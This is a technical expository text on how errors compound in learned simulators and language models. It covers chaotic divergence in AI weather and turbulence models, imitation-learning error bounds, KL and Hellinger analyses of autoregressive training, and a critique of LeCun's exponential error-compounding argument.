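*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates the error growth rate $\lambda$ for a set of AI weather models at 0.3 to 0.5 per day, so errors double every 1.4 to 2.3 days. If errors double every 1.5 days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by 1.5 days, a tenfold reduction extends it by 5 days, and a thousandfold reduction by 15. The paper estimates $\lambda$ from the slope of forecast error against lead time, which combines the growth of old errors with the new errors that each step adds.

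The error stops growing once the forecast is unrelated to the real state. If a quantity has standard deviation $\sigma$ around its long-run mean, two unrelated values have a root-mean-square difference of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. Always forecasting the mean gives a root-mean-square error of $\sigma$. Once a perfect simulator's forecast is unrelated to the real state, its error is therefore 41% larger than the error from always forecasting the mean.

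In the atmosphere, smaller errors double faster, because small eddies amplify errors faster than large weather systems do. If the first halving of the initial error extends the forecast by 1.5 days, and each further halving adds 30% less than the one before, the next gains are 1.05 days, 0.74 days and so on. The total gain never exceeds 5 days, however small the initial error. This finite limit on prediction is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

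AI weather models seem to lack the rapid early growth of tiny disturbances. In the experiments in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in two physics-based models, the weather model ICON and the climate model PlaSim. Learned models did not show this growth, even when they emulated PlaSim. For large disturbances, both kinds of model showed similar exponential growth over several days.

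The inequality $\varepsilon\ge\frac12(K_P-K_Q)\,d$, from the discussion of limiting a model's Lipschitz constant, suggests that a model can have a small one-step error and still greatly underestimate how fast nearby states separate. If the true rule stretches a difference of $d=0.001$ tenfold in one step and the model leaves it unchanged, the model's one-step error could be as small as 0.0045, which would barely affect the training loss. This insensitivity may even improve the model's path scores, but an ensemble of its forecasts from almost identical starts would spread too slowly.

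### Path, distribution and long-run statistics

The doubling rule on a circle of circumference 1, this time without noise, can be used to distinguish three things a simulator might get right. The model doubles the state and then adds 0.0007. The table compares it with the true rule for three starting conditions: a state known exactly, a state known to lie in an arc of length 1/1024, and a state equally likely to be anywhere on the circle.

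| Step | Distance between the two paths, exact start | $\delta_n$, start known to within 1/1024 | $\delta_n$, start anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.284 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.433 | 0 | 0 |

The first column gives the path forecast, and the second gives the forecast of the distribution of outcomes. At each step, the true arc and the model's arc both double in length, and the model's arc lies further from the true one. At step 10, both arcs cover the whole circle, and the two distributions are identical. The third column gives long-run statistics, which this model reproduces perfectly even though every path it generates is wrong.

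The zeros are specific to this example, because adding a constant to a uniform distribution on a circle leaves it uniform. In general, a system has an *invariant measure*, a distribution that one step of the rule leaves unchanged, and a learned model settles on one of its own. In *Watch your neighbors* (2026), the distance between simulated and real states eventually levelled off, but the model's invariant measure could differ from that of the data. With ordinary training, the model's invariant measure became less accurate as noise in the training data increased. So when the error levels off, the model may have settled permanently on the wrong statistics.

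*Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) trains a model to match the invariant measure. It relies on *ergodicity*, meaning that the average along one typical long path equals the average under the invariant measure. One long recording is therefore enough to estimate that measure, and the model doesn't need to follow the recorded path.

*Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) describes a typical test. Each model runs from 500 starting states for 50 Lyapunov times, as does a high-accuracy numerical solver. The researchers discard the first 5 Lyapunov times and pool the remaining states into two clouds of 450,000, one from the model and one from the solver. The comparison doesn't depend on which path a state came from, so a model isn't penalized for departing from the solver's path. It doesn't depend on order either, so shuffling a model's output in time would not change its score. The researchers therefore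 test separately how the model moves from one state to the next.

According to the review *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), a learned simulator that runs on its own output will eventually diverge on any sufficiently hard problem. But quite long stable rollouts are possible when the system's statistics do not change over time. The review also describes cases in which a learned simulator accumulated error more favourably than the numerical solver that produced its training data.

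### Why squared error removes fine detail

For a next state $X$ with conditional mean $m$, any single prediction $f$ has an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}|X-f|^2=\mathbb{E}|X-m|^2+|m-f|^2 ,$$

so the best prediction is $m$, the average of all possible next states. Averaging hits small features hardest. Suppose a forecast is uncertain about the position of a wave pattern by 100 km (one standard deviation). The average over all positions keeps 95% of the height of a wave 2,000 km long, but only 11% of the height of one 300 km long. Each possible outcome contains the short wave at full height, and the average has almost lost it.

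A generator that samples can place the short wave at full height in a plausible position in each sample, and the differences between samples show how uncertain that position is. This can raise its path error by up to a factor of $\sqrt2$.

That penalty is relative to the true mean at the same lead time. A model trained on squared error does not produce that mean in a rollout, because applying a one-step average ten times does not give the average state after ten steps. From the second step on, the model receives a blurred field that no real flow resembles, so exposure bias adds error on top of the blur. A sampler can therefore have lower path error than the squared-error model.

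Randomness during training can also help a simulator that doesn't sample when it runs. Liao, Guilleminot and Tarokh (*Stable by Construction*, 2026) train a model with random disturbances in a compressed representation of the flow, then roll out only its mean. On three fluid benchmarks, the model was more stable than deterministic models and models with simple added noise. It cannot represent a spread of outcomes because it returns only one path from each starting state.

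### Turbulence

*Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (Yang and Xue, 2026) compares a sampling generator, MeLISA, with *neural operators*, deterministic networks that map one flow field to later ones. The main test uses 70 simulations of Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional fluid kept in motion by a wave-shaped force. Each simulation has 320 frames on a 256 × 256 grid. Every model starts from two real frames and produces four new frames at a time.

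| Model | Path error, first 40 frames | Spectral error, 320 frames | Error in fluctuation energy | Error in mixing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLISA, smallest (3.7 million parameters) | 0.130 | 0.353 | 6.89 | 0.065 |
| MeLISA, 10.5 million parameters | 0.194 | 0.450 | 5.17 | 0.096 |
| MeLISA, largest (150 million parameters) | 0.174 | 0.342 | 4.73 | 0.130 |
| Fourier neural operator | 0.192 | 1.15 | 5.72 | 0.168 |
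| U-shaped neural operator | 0.187 | 1.42 | 6.00 | 0.338 |

The path error is relative to the size of the true flow. The spectral error is the average gap between the logarithms of the two energy spectra, which give the share of energy at each scale. A spectral error of 1.15 means the shares are typically wrong by a factor of about 3, and 0.35 means a factor of 1.4. The mixing rate is how fast a flow loses its resemblance to its own past.

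The neural operators had lower path error only in the first few steps. They quickly lost fine detail during the rollout, while MeLISA's spectral error soon settled at a steady level. Results on the other measures were more mixed. MeLISA's 10.5-million-parameter version did not beat either neural operator on path error, and its smallest version was worse than both on fluctuation energy. On a second dataset, a two-dimensional slice of turbulent channel flow, the best MeLISA path error was 0.040, against 0.058 for the best neural operator, but the best spectral errors were practically equal.

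Sampling alone did not prevent blur. When Yang and Xue removed a training term that compares the predicted change between frames with the real change, a 58-million-parameter MeLISA drifted towards an average flow, and its spectral error rose from 0.54 to 1.46. They argue that the term makes the model reproduce how quickly the flow loses its correlation with the past. But the term is a squared error, which a conditional mean also minimises, so the experiment shows that the term helped but does not explain why.

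Yang and Xue also ran the models for up to 9,998 frames, about 31 times the length of a simulation. Judged by eye, all the MeLISA versions remained stable and produced plausible flows. No real simulation of that length was available for comparison, so the result does not show that the long-run statistics are right.

Generators can also produce too much fine detail. In Armegioiu's shock-wave benchmark, the simulator with a memory of earlier states had a relative velocity error after twenty steps of about 0.58 in the largest features and about 30 in the finest. A simulator that produced no fine detail would have an error of 1 in the finest features, so this one must have produced far too much. Memory reduced the errors in the largest features by 30% to 61% but hardly changed the velocity errors in the finest features.

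The relative errors of 1.69 and 1.72 after ten steps on this benchmark are too large for chaotic divergence from the true trajectory to be the whole explanation. Two unrelated flows of the same overall size have a relative error of at most about $\sqrt2=1.41$.

In the work on chaotic flows, Armegioiu also proves a limit on how much detail a grid leaves out. If the typical velocity difference between points a distance $r$ apart grows like $r^s$, the part of the flow beyond resolution $k$ is at most a constant times $k^{-s}$. In the classical theory of three-dimensional turbulence, $s=1/3$, so doubling the resolution lowers this limit by only 21%, and halving the limit takes eight times the resolution in every direction.

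### Weather

*Tyche*, which moves in six-hour steps, was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, for 1979 to 2017 and tested on 2020. The table compares the root-mean-square errors of one sampled *Tyche* forecast with those of GraphCast, a deterministic model retrained for the comparison on the same coarse grid.

| Lead time | Wind near the ground: GraphCast | Wind: *Tyche* | Sea-level pressure: GraphCast | Pressure: *Tyche* |
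|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 1 day | 0.96 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| 3 days | 2.21 | 2.13 | 2.86 | 2.49 |
| 7 days | 3.97 | 3.89 | 6.64 | 6.03 |
| 10 days | 4.94 | 4.71 | 10.28 | 8.58 |

For wind, the deterministic model is ahead until the sampler overtakes it on day 3. *Tyche*'s pressure error grows at a relative rate of 0.49 per day between days 1 and 3, which agrees with the Lyapunov estimate above. The rate then falls to 0.22 per day between days 3 and 7 and 0.12 per day between days 7 and 10 as the error approaches saturation.

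A single sample can have a low error because it is too smooth. The developers also report the error of the average of 20 samples, which allows a check for this. If the samples and the real weather were interchangeable draws from one distribution, a single sample's error would be $\sqrt{2/(1+1/20)}=1.38$ times the error of the average. For pressure, the ratio is 1.31 at day 1 and 1.18 at day 10. By day 10, the samples either vary too little or share a common error.

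The *spread-skill ratio* divides the spread of an ensemble by the error of its average, and should be close to 1. It works out to about 0.65 at day 10 for the pressure figures. The developers report that the ratio for winds higher in the atmosphere settles close to 1 after a short adjustment.

The paper also uses winds to compare *Tyche* with the leading operational ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. That ensemble solves the physical equations from slightly different starting conditions. With 20 members per system and lead times up to ten days, *Tyche*'s error and CRPS grow much like those of the European ensemble and GenCast. The paper shows these results as curves without a table of scores, so they support rough parity better than superiority.

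CRPS has a direct link to Wasserstein distance. If $F$ is the model's cumulative distribution for one quantity at one place and $G$ is the true one, then

$$\text{expected CRPS}-\text{best possible CRPS}=\int (F-G)^2\,dz,\qquad W=\int|F-G|\,dz .$$

Because $|F-G|$ is at most 1, the excess score is at most $W$. In the plus-or-minus-1 system, the "no change" model has an excess of 0.5 and a Wasserstein distance of 1. If the quantity stays within a range of length $R$, $W$ is at most $\sqrt{R}$ times the square root of the excess. An excess of 0.01 degrees over a 40-degree range therefore still allows a Wasserstein distance of up to 0.63 degrees. For real weather, nobody knows the best possible score, so CRPS can rank two models but can't measure $\delta_n$.

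### The bounds beside the measured curves

Most of these experiments come with a theorem or a companion theorem, but none of the theorems predicts a measured curve.

| Work | Growth factor in the bound | Measured or assumed? | Curve from the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tyche* | Lipschitz constant of the true weather | assumed | error and CRPS of single variables to day 10 |
| Armegioiu, simulators with memory | one factor per step of the true equations | assumed | relative path error after 10 and 20 steps |
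| Armegioiu, chaotic flows | average strain, with more weight where flows differ | defined by a formula, without a measured value | none, since the main results are theorems |
| Yang and Xue | no Wasserstein bound | | path, spectral and energy errors |

The Lyapunov estimates give a rough idea of how loose the weather bound is. Growth of 0.3 to 0.5 per day means a factor of 1.08 to 1.13 per six-hour step. *Tyche* states that the Lipschitz constant in its theorem is not a Lyapunov exponent. If the constant were nevertheless as small as these factors, the bound after 40 steps would be 245 to 1,107 times the one-step error. The measured error at day 10 is 18 times the six-hour error for pressure, 9 times for wind and 5 times for temperature. The comparison is inexact, because the measured errors include real uncertainty and the bound concerns the distance between distributions. Even so, most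 of the gap arises because the real error saturates, while the geometric sum keeps growing past the distance between two unrelated states.

For the fluid simulators, the measured curve is closer to the quantity in the theorem. The reference simulation is deterministic, so from an exactly known start, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance of the samples from the true state. The growth factor, however, has not been measured. On the shock-wave benchmark with memory, the error after ten steps is 21 times the one-step error on real inputs. Without stretching, ten errors of equal size could add up to at most ten times the one-step error, so either the flow stretched them or the simulator was less accurate on its own output. After twenty steps, the error is only 9 times the one-step error. No single growth factor fits both figures, and the two explanations can't be told apart without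 measuring the factor at each step.

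## How fast does error grow when the outputs are discrete tokens?

For text, nobody has to measure the growth factor. Take the state to be the whole text so far, and give any two different texts a distance of 1, so that Wasserstein distance equals total variation. Two different texts stay different whatever comes after them, so a step neither shrinks nor stretches the distance, and $K_P=K_Q=1$ for every language model. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the teacher-forced error at step $h$, which here is the one-step total variation averaged over real texts, and let $\varepsilon$ be its average over all $H$ steps. The recursion gives

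$$\delta_H\;\le\;\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_H\;=\;H\varepsilon .$$

The state contains every earlier token, so $\delta_H$ also measures the distance between the two distributions over whole sequences. This distance grows at most linearly. But total variation depends only on whether a text has departed from what a person would have written, so a text with one odd word counts the same as one that turns to nonsense. It does not measure how much damage follows a departure, which researchers first worked out for robots and simulated drivers.

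### Writing as imitation

Block and colleagues trained their simulated walkers by behaviour cloning, which copies an expert's actions from recordings. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that teacher forcing is behaviour cloning with a particular loss. The expert is whoever wrote the training text, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The environment only appends that token, so the model's choice of token is the only source of error.

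Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic bound on behaviour cloning. Suppose each step of a task costs between 0 and 1. Let the imitator and the expert run side by side, paired so that they choose the same action as often as possible. While they agree, they are in the same situation, and it is one the expert really visits. The chance that they first disagree at step $j$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_j$, and the chance that they have disagreed by step $h$ is at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_h$. After a disagreement, the imitator might pay 1 at every step where the expert pays nothing. Adding up the steps gives

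$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\varepsilon_j\;=\;\sum_{j=1}^{H}(H-j+1)\,\varepsilon_j\;\le\;H^2\varepsilon .$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the number of steps at which the model can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect. If the error is the same at every step, the middle expression is $H(H+1)\varepsilon/2$, about half the final bound.

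At the other extreme, a mistake affects only its own step and the total is $H\varepsilon$. Arora and colleagues place the extra error of a language model between $H\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon$, and report near-quadratic growth for GPT-2. The lower end describes a scenario, not a proven minimum, because a model whose mistakes led it into very predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, could have a smaller error on its own output than on real text.

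The upper end does not strictly apply to their measure either. They define the per-step error as a KL divergence and assume it is at least as large as the probability of a mistake, but for small errors the KL is usually smaller. For example, a coin that lands heads 55% of the time differs from a fair coin by 0.05 in total variation but only 0.005 in KL. The KL at a single step can also exceed 1 on garbled text, which the derivation does not allow for.

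### One mistake in a thousand tokens

Suppose a model matches human writing exactly, except that at each step it produces an impossible token with probability 0.001. If no mistake is ever repaired, step $h$ is wrong whenever a mistake has occurred by then, and the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^h\big).$$

| Length $H$ | Wrong steps if mistakes don't spread | Wrong steps if no mistake is repaired | Bound $H^2\varepsilon$ |
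|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

At 1,000 tokens, the same one-step error can produce an average of one wrong token or 368. The unrepaired column grows quadratically only while most texts are still free of mistakes, which is roughly the first $1/\varepsilon$ steps. After that, almost every text contains a mistake, and the column grows by about one per step. At 10,000 tokens, the bound is ten times the length of the text.

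Mistakes can also undo each other. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula from earlier work on sequence prediction, in which the expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps is

$$\frac H2-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12 .$$

The same formula holds in a simple case where the true sequence repeats its first bit forever and the model copies the previous bit but flips it with probability $\varepsilon$. After one flip, the model copies the wrong bit until a second flip corrects it. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $H=1{,}000$, the formula gives 284 wrong steps, fewer than 368 but still hundreds of times as many as under teacher forcing.

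How much a mistake harms a long text depends on whether a competent writer could carry on from it. Ross and colleagues measure this with $u$, the most that one wrong action, followed by perfect play from the expert, can add to the total cost. If $\varepsilon$ is now the own-output error, the extra cost over $H$ steps is at most $uH\varepsilon$. With $u = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is at most 10 over 1,000 steps. They note that $u$ stays bounded when the influence of the past on the expert's process fades quickly, which is also the condition that makes the Wasserstein bound level off. A misspelt word has a small $u$, because a person would carry on writing. A wrong figure early in a calculation can have a $u$ close to the number of steps left, because correct arithmetic applied to a wrong figure gives a wrong answer.

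This better rate requires the model to be accurate on texts it wrote itself, while the quadratic bound requires accuracy only on real texts.

### A choice that cannot be undone

*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* gives a three-state example that attains the quadratic rate. The 2020 paper uses discounted rewards, but a fixed horizon works the same way. An agent starts in one state, and its first action sends it to one of two others, where it stays. The expert goes to the good state with probability 0.9 and the imitator with probability 0.85. Suppose that each of the $H$ steps has cost 1 on a path to the bad state and cost 0 on a path to the good state.

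The imitator takes the bad path 5 percentage points more often, so its extra cost is $0.05H$. Its error is 0.05 at the first step and 0 afterward, when no mistake is possible. Its average error over all $H$ steps is therefore $\varepsilon=0.05/H$, and the extra cost is exactly $H^2\varepsilon$. For $H=1{,}000$, the average error is 0.00005 and the extra cost is 50.

A text can have this structure if its first word commits the writer to "yes" or "no". But the quadratic rate here comes partly from averaging. The total one-step error is 0.05 at any length, and the loss from running the model on its own output grows linearly in $H$. The second factor of $H$ appears only because the calculation averages one early error over all the steps.

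*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that Ross and Bagnell's example concerns one particular imitator, which departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$. Actual behaviour cloning would make no mistakes in that example after seeing a single expert recording. So the example shows that a given one-step error can lead to a very large total error, but not that learning from recordings must produce that one-step error. To show that learning from recordings has unavoidable error, the 2020 paper proves separate lower bounds, in terms of the number of recordings, that hold for any learner.

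### Adding up the log loss

The log loss has a property that makes the move from steps to sequences exact. Both the real and the learned probability of a text are products of one-step probabilities, so the log of their ratio is a sum. Averaging that sum over real texts gives the *chain rule* for KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{1:H}\,\|\,Q_{1:H})=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid w_{<h})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid w_{<h})\big)\Big].$$

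Here $P_{1:H}$ and $Q_{1:H}$ are the distributions over whole sequences, and $w_{<h}$ is the real text before token $h$. The left side concerns texts that the model would write from beginning to end. The right side contains only one-step errors on real texts, which teacher forcing reduces. The two sides are equal, with no growth factor and no term for the model's own histories.

*Pinsker's inequality*, $2\,\mathrm{TV}^2\le\mathrm{KL}$, then bounds the total variation. If each of 1,000 steps has a KL of 0.001 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the sequence KL is 1 nat and the total variation is at most $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$. At 0.01 nats per step, the sequence KL is 10 nats and the bound is 2.24, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1.

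These bounds can be compared with the exact total variation for the model that produces impossible tokens. If each token is impossible with probability 0.001, the one-step KL is $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001 nats, and the total variation over 1,000 tokens is 0.63, the probability that the text contains at least one impossible token. At a mistake rate of 0.01, the total variation is 0.99996. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound there, but the total variation is already close to its maximum of 1.

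For other kinds of error, adding the one-step total variations directly gives a worse bound. A KL of 0.001 per step allows a one-step total variation of up to 0.022, and over 1,000 steps these can add up to 22. The chain rule adds the KLs before taking the square root, so its bound grows like $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$.

A large total variation does not have to mean bad text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that total variation equals the largest possible loss in average quality, over every way of scoring a text from 0 to 1. Some of those scoring rules have little to do with quality. Suppose a writer chooses between two synonyms at every token and picks each half the time, while the model picks the first 52.2% of the time. The model's error is also about 0.001 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the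 total variation is about 0.52, because counting the synonyms often reveals which text is the model's, but hardly any reader would care about the difference.

### Why exposure bias drops out

The chain rule needs no smoothness condition, and the calculation no longer seems to account for how a model behaves after its own mistakes. In the continuous examples, two models with the same teacher-forced error could end up 0.02 or 10 away from the truth, and only a smoothness condition could distinguish them.

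This follows from the same coupling argument. Up to the first departure, the generated text is one that a person could have written, so the error on real texts controls how often a departure happens. After that, the text counts as a complete error in total variation. Later mistakes cannot increase that error, so accuracy on generated histories does not matter.

Exposure bias matters again when we measure how many tokens in a text are wrong, rather than whether it contains a mistake. One version of the model with impossible tokens might continue sensibly after a mistake, while another writes nonsense until the end. The two are identical on real histories, so they have the same training loss and the same sequence KL. Their total variation is also the same, 0.63 at 1,000 tokens, but the first averages one wrong token per text and the second averages 368. The same loss on real text is compatible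 with any expected number of wrong tokens between $H\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon$, and the chain rule cannot be used to determine where a particular model falls in that range.

### Learning from a finite number of texts

So far we have taken the one-step error as given, but a learner has to achieve it from data. Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that this need not get harder as texts get longer, and Rohatgi and colleagues start from their theorem.

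The theorem measures error in *squared Hellinger distance*,

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\int\big(\sqrt{dP}-\sqrt{dQ}\big)^2 ,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. Total variation is at most $D_H$. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of candidate models, one of which is exactly right, and let the learner pick the one with the lowest log loss on $N$ independent texts. With probability at least 99%,

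$$D_H^2(P_{1:H},Q_{1:H})\;\le\;\frac{2\ln(100\,|\Pi|)}{N}.$$

The length $H$ does not appear in the theorem's bound. Since $N$ counts texts, not tokens, longer texts neither tighten nor loosen the bound.

A coin with an unknown bias makes this plausible. Suppose each text is a run of $H$ tosses and the learner estimates the bias from $N$ runs. It has seen $NH$ tosses, so the expected KL per toss is about $1/(2NH)$. Over a new run of $H$ tosses, this adds up to about $1/(2N)$, whatever $H$ is. With 1,000 runs, the sequence KL is about 0.0005. Longer runs have more tosses to predict, but they also provide more data for estimating the same single bias.

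The argument requires the same parameters at every step. If each position had its own coin, each coin would get only $N$ tosses, and the sequence KL would be $H/(2N)$, or 0.5 for 1,000 runs of 1,000 tosses. In the theorem, this effect appears in the number of candidates, $|\Pi|$. A separate choice among $M$ one-step models at each position gives $|\Pi|=M^H$, so $\ln|\Pi|=H\ln M$.

The guarantee is even tighter for an expert with only one possible continuation. If the model gives that continuation probability $p$, the total variation distance is $1-p$, which is at most the squared Hellinger distance, $2(1-\sqrt p)$. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 therefore limits the total variation distance to 0.01, compared with 0.1 for a general expert.

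Foster, Block and Misra trained imitators with the log loss on two control tasks, the simulated walker Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, which has discrete actions. They rescaled the reward so that its size did not depend on the horizon, and measured how far each imitator fell short of its expert. The shortfall was the same at every horizon on Walker2d, and it shrank slightly as the horizon grew on BeamRider.

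After rescaling, a constant shortfall means the total cost grows in proportion to $H$. The experiments are therefore evidence against quadratic growth on these tasks, and they are consistent with each mistake adding a fixed amount to the total cost. They can't establish whether the theorem is the reason, because an expert walker that recovers from stumbles would give the same result through a small $u$.

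The guarantee is also weaker when text is scored token by token, because the maximum score is then $H$ instead of 1, which brings back one factor of $H$. It is very weak for neural networks because it depends on the number of candidate models. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the theorem would need about 2.2 billion texts to bring $D_H^2$ down to 0.01. Rohatgi and colleagues note that error depends more heavily on the horizon when the loss is squared error or a plain mistake count than when it is log loss, even if one candidate is exactly right. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that errors can compound exponentially.

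For text, the hardest assumption to accept is that one of the candidate models is exactly right. A network of practical size probably can't represent the exact distribution of everything people write. The assumption also fails when a small model is trained to copy a large one, and it may fail when a robot's controller sees less than the person who demonstrated the task.

### When no candidate is right

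Statisticians call this *misspecification*. The natural request is then that the learner do nearly as well as the best candidate:

$$\text{error of the chosen model}\;\le\;C\times(\text{error of the best candidate})+(\text{a term that vanishes with more data}).$$

If $C$ stays constant as texts get longer, the training method adds no compounding of its own.

Rohatgi and colleagues find that $C$ grows with $H$ when error is measured in squared Hellinger distance. The log loss achieves a $C$ of roughly $HG$, where $G$ is the largest log ratio, at any single step, between a token's true probability and the probability a candidate model gives it. They show that this dependence persists with unlimited data. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, measure both errors in sequence KL instead and find that $C$ can be arbitrarily close to 1 at any length. They call the growth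 with $H$ an artefact of the choice of measure.

Both results are correct, and an example with two candidates shows how. In this example, each text has 1,000 tokens, and one text in 10,000 is in a rare language.

- Candidate A writes ordinary texts perfectly. In the rare language, every token after the first gets only a tenth of its true probability.
- Candidate B is slightly wrong everywhere. At each token, it makes a fifty-fifty choice with odds of 51 to 49.

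| | Sequence KL | Squared Hellinger distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.23 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Candidate B | 0.20 | 0.098 | 0.25 |

A's KL is $0.0001\times999\times\ln10$. With unlimited data, the log loss selects B, the candidate with the smaller sequence KL. This is the best possible choice in KL, so $C=1$, but B is about 490 times worse than A in squared Hellinger distance. Once A has assigned far too little probability to a text, KL still adds a penalty for every further token, so the total grows with the length of the text. Hellinger distance counts that text only once.

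A standard inequality connects the two results. Squared Hellinger distance is never larger than KL, and KL is at most $2+HG$ times squared Hellinger distance. A chosen model within a constant factor of the best in KL is therefore within a factor of order $HG$ of the best in squared Hellinger distance. So the factor of $H$ that Rohatgi and colleagues found comes from converting between the two measures, and the example comes within a small constant of the largest factor this conversion allows.

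Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different training method can, in principle, keep $C$ constant as $H$ grows. The *$\rho$-estimator* compares each candidate, on whole texts, with the alternative that scores best against it, and it replaces the log of the probability ratio with a function that stays between $-1$ and 1. In the example, each rare text could then count against A by at most one unit, so A would win. The method is impractical for large models because it requires searching over pairs of candidates and computing products of $H$ ratios.

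Their other results make a computationally efficient substitute unlikely. For a simplified class of language models, with fixed features and one adjustable weight per feature, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can do much better than an error factor that grows with $H$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, they can divide the factor by any chosen constant, but larger constants take more computation. They also prove that every method that trains by adding up one-step losses has a $C$ of at least order $H$. In the example used for this proof, however, the best candidate's error is only $2^{-H}$, so multiplying it by $H$ would not matter in practice. Their lower bound for the ordinary log loss doesn't have this weakness.

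The two measures also differ in how much data they require. In the table, $M$ is the number of candidate one-step models and $N$ is the number of training texts.

| Measure | Factor $C$ | Data term, same model at every step | Data term, separate model at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger (Rohatgi and colleagues) | order $H$ | $\ln M/N$ | $H\ln M/N$ |
| Sequence KL (Xu and colleagues) | constant | $H\ln M/N$ | $H\ln(HM)/N$ |

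Under KL, the data term can grow with $H$ even if every step shares one model, because the model may be misspecified. The coin with a single bias avoids this growth because its model is correct. Suppose instead that a person tosses a fair coin once and writes down the result $H$ times, while every candidate treats the tokens as separate tosses. Each text then provides evidence from only one toss, so the learner estimates the bias from $N$ tosses instead of $NH$. The resulting error recurs at all $H$ steps, and the excess KL is about $H/(2N)$. In this extreme case the excess hardly matters, because at 1,000 tokens even the best candidate is 692 nats from the truth.

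A 2025 workshop abstract by the same researchers, *Autoregressive Learning under Joint KL Analysis*, stated that any learner that must choose one of the candidates has an error of order $H^2$. The 2026 paper reduces this to order $H$ for the two cases in the table and keeps $H^2$ for candidates whose steps depend on one another in more complicated ways. Even there, the proof works only if $HG$ is at most about 4, so it does not establish quadratic growth for long texts at a fixed $G$.

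Xu and colleagues argue for KL because training minimises it and because more data can shrink a factor of $H$ in the data term. This is a fair reason to use KL to analyse training, but it is less reassuring about long texts. The constant $C$ multiplies the sequence KL of the best candidate, which more data cannot reduce. By the chain rule, this KL is a sum over $H$ steps, and Xu and colleagues say that it typically grows with length.

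If the best candidate model falls short by 0.001 nats per token, its sequence KL is 1 at 1,000 tokens and 10 at 10,000. Pinsker's inequality gives no information from 2,000 tokens on. Perfect training on unlimited data would not change this limit, and only a richer set of candidate models could.

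## Do language models get worse as their output gets longer?

The earlier model that produces an impossible token with probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a mistake. The same calculation is the basis of a well-known argument against language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta, made it in the lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers (a single number here, unlike the function $e(x)$ used earlier). A text of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

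$$(1-e)^n .$$

This probability halves roughly every $\ln 2/e$ tokens, or about 70 tokens at $e=1\%$ and 700 at $0.1\%$. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models are doomed without a major redesign. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated the claim in September 2025.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the error probability is the same at every position, that errors at different positions are independent, and that no error can be repaired (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

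Independence matters less than it seems to. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ takes the text outside the set of correct answers, given that the text was still inside it before. By the chain rule of probability, a text of $n$ tokens is correct with probability exactly

$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n),$$

whether or not errors are independent. So the important question is how $e_t$ changes along the text. If it is always 1%, the probability after 1,000 tokens is 0.004%. If it starts near 1% and falls as $1/(100+t)$, the product simplifies to $100/(100+n)$, which is 9% after 1,000 tokens.

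Whether a model can repair an error depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose a model writes a wrong sum and corrects it three lines later. If only the final answer has to be right, the text never left the set of correct answers, and the wrong sum does not count towards $e$. If every line has to be right, the text failed at the wrong sum, and the correction cannot change that.

In the online discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter rejected the argument outright because of this kind of self-correction. When a model reasons in writing, its probability of ending up wrong can rise and then fall, so error does not have to accumulate. Another commenter replied that the gap between the model's distribution and the real one still grows with length, which eventually forces the model to work on inputs far from its training data. That gap is the sequence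 KL, which can be large even for good text, as in the example with the two synonyms.

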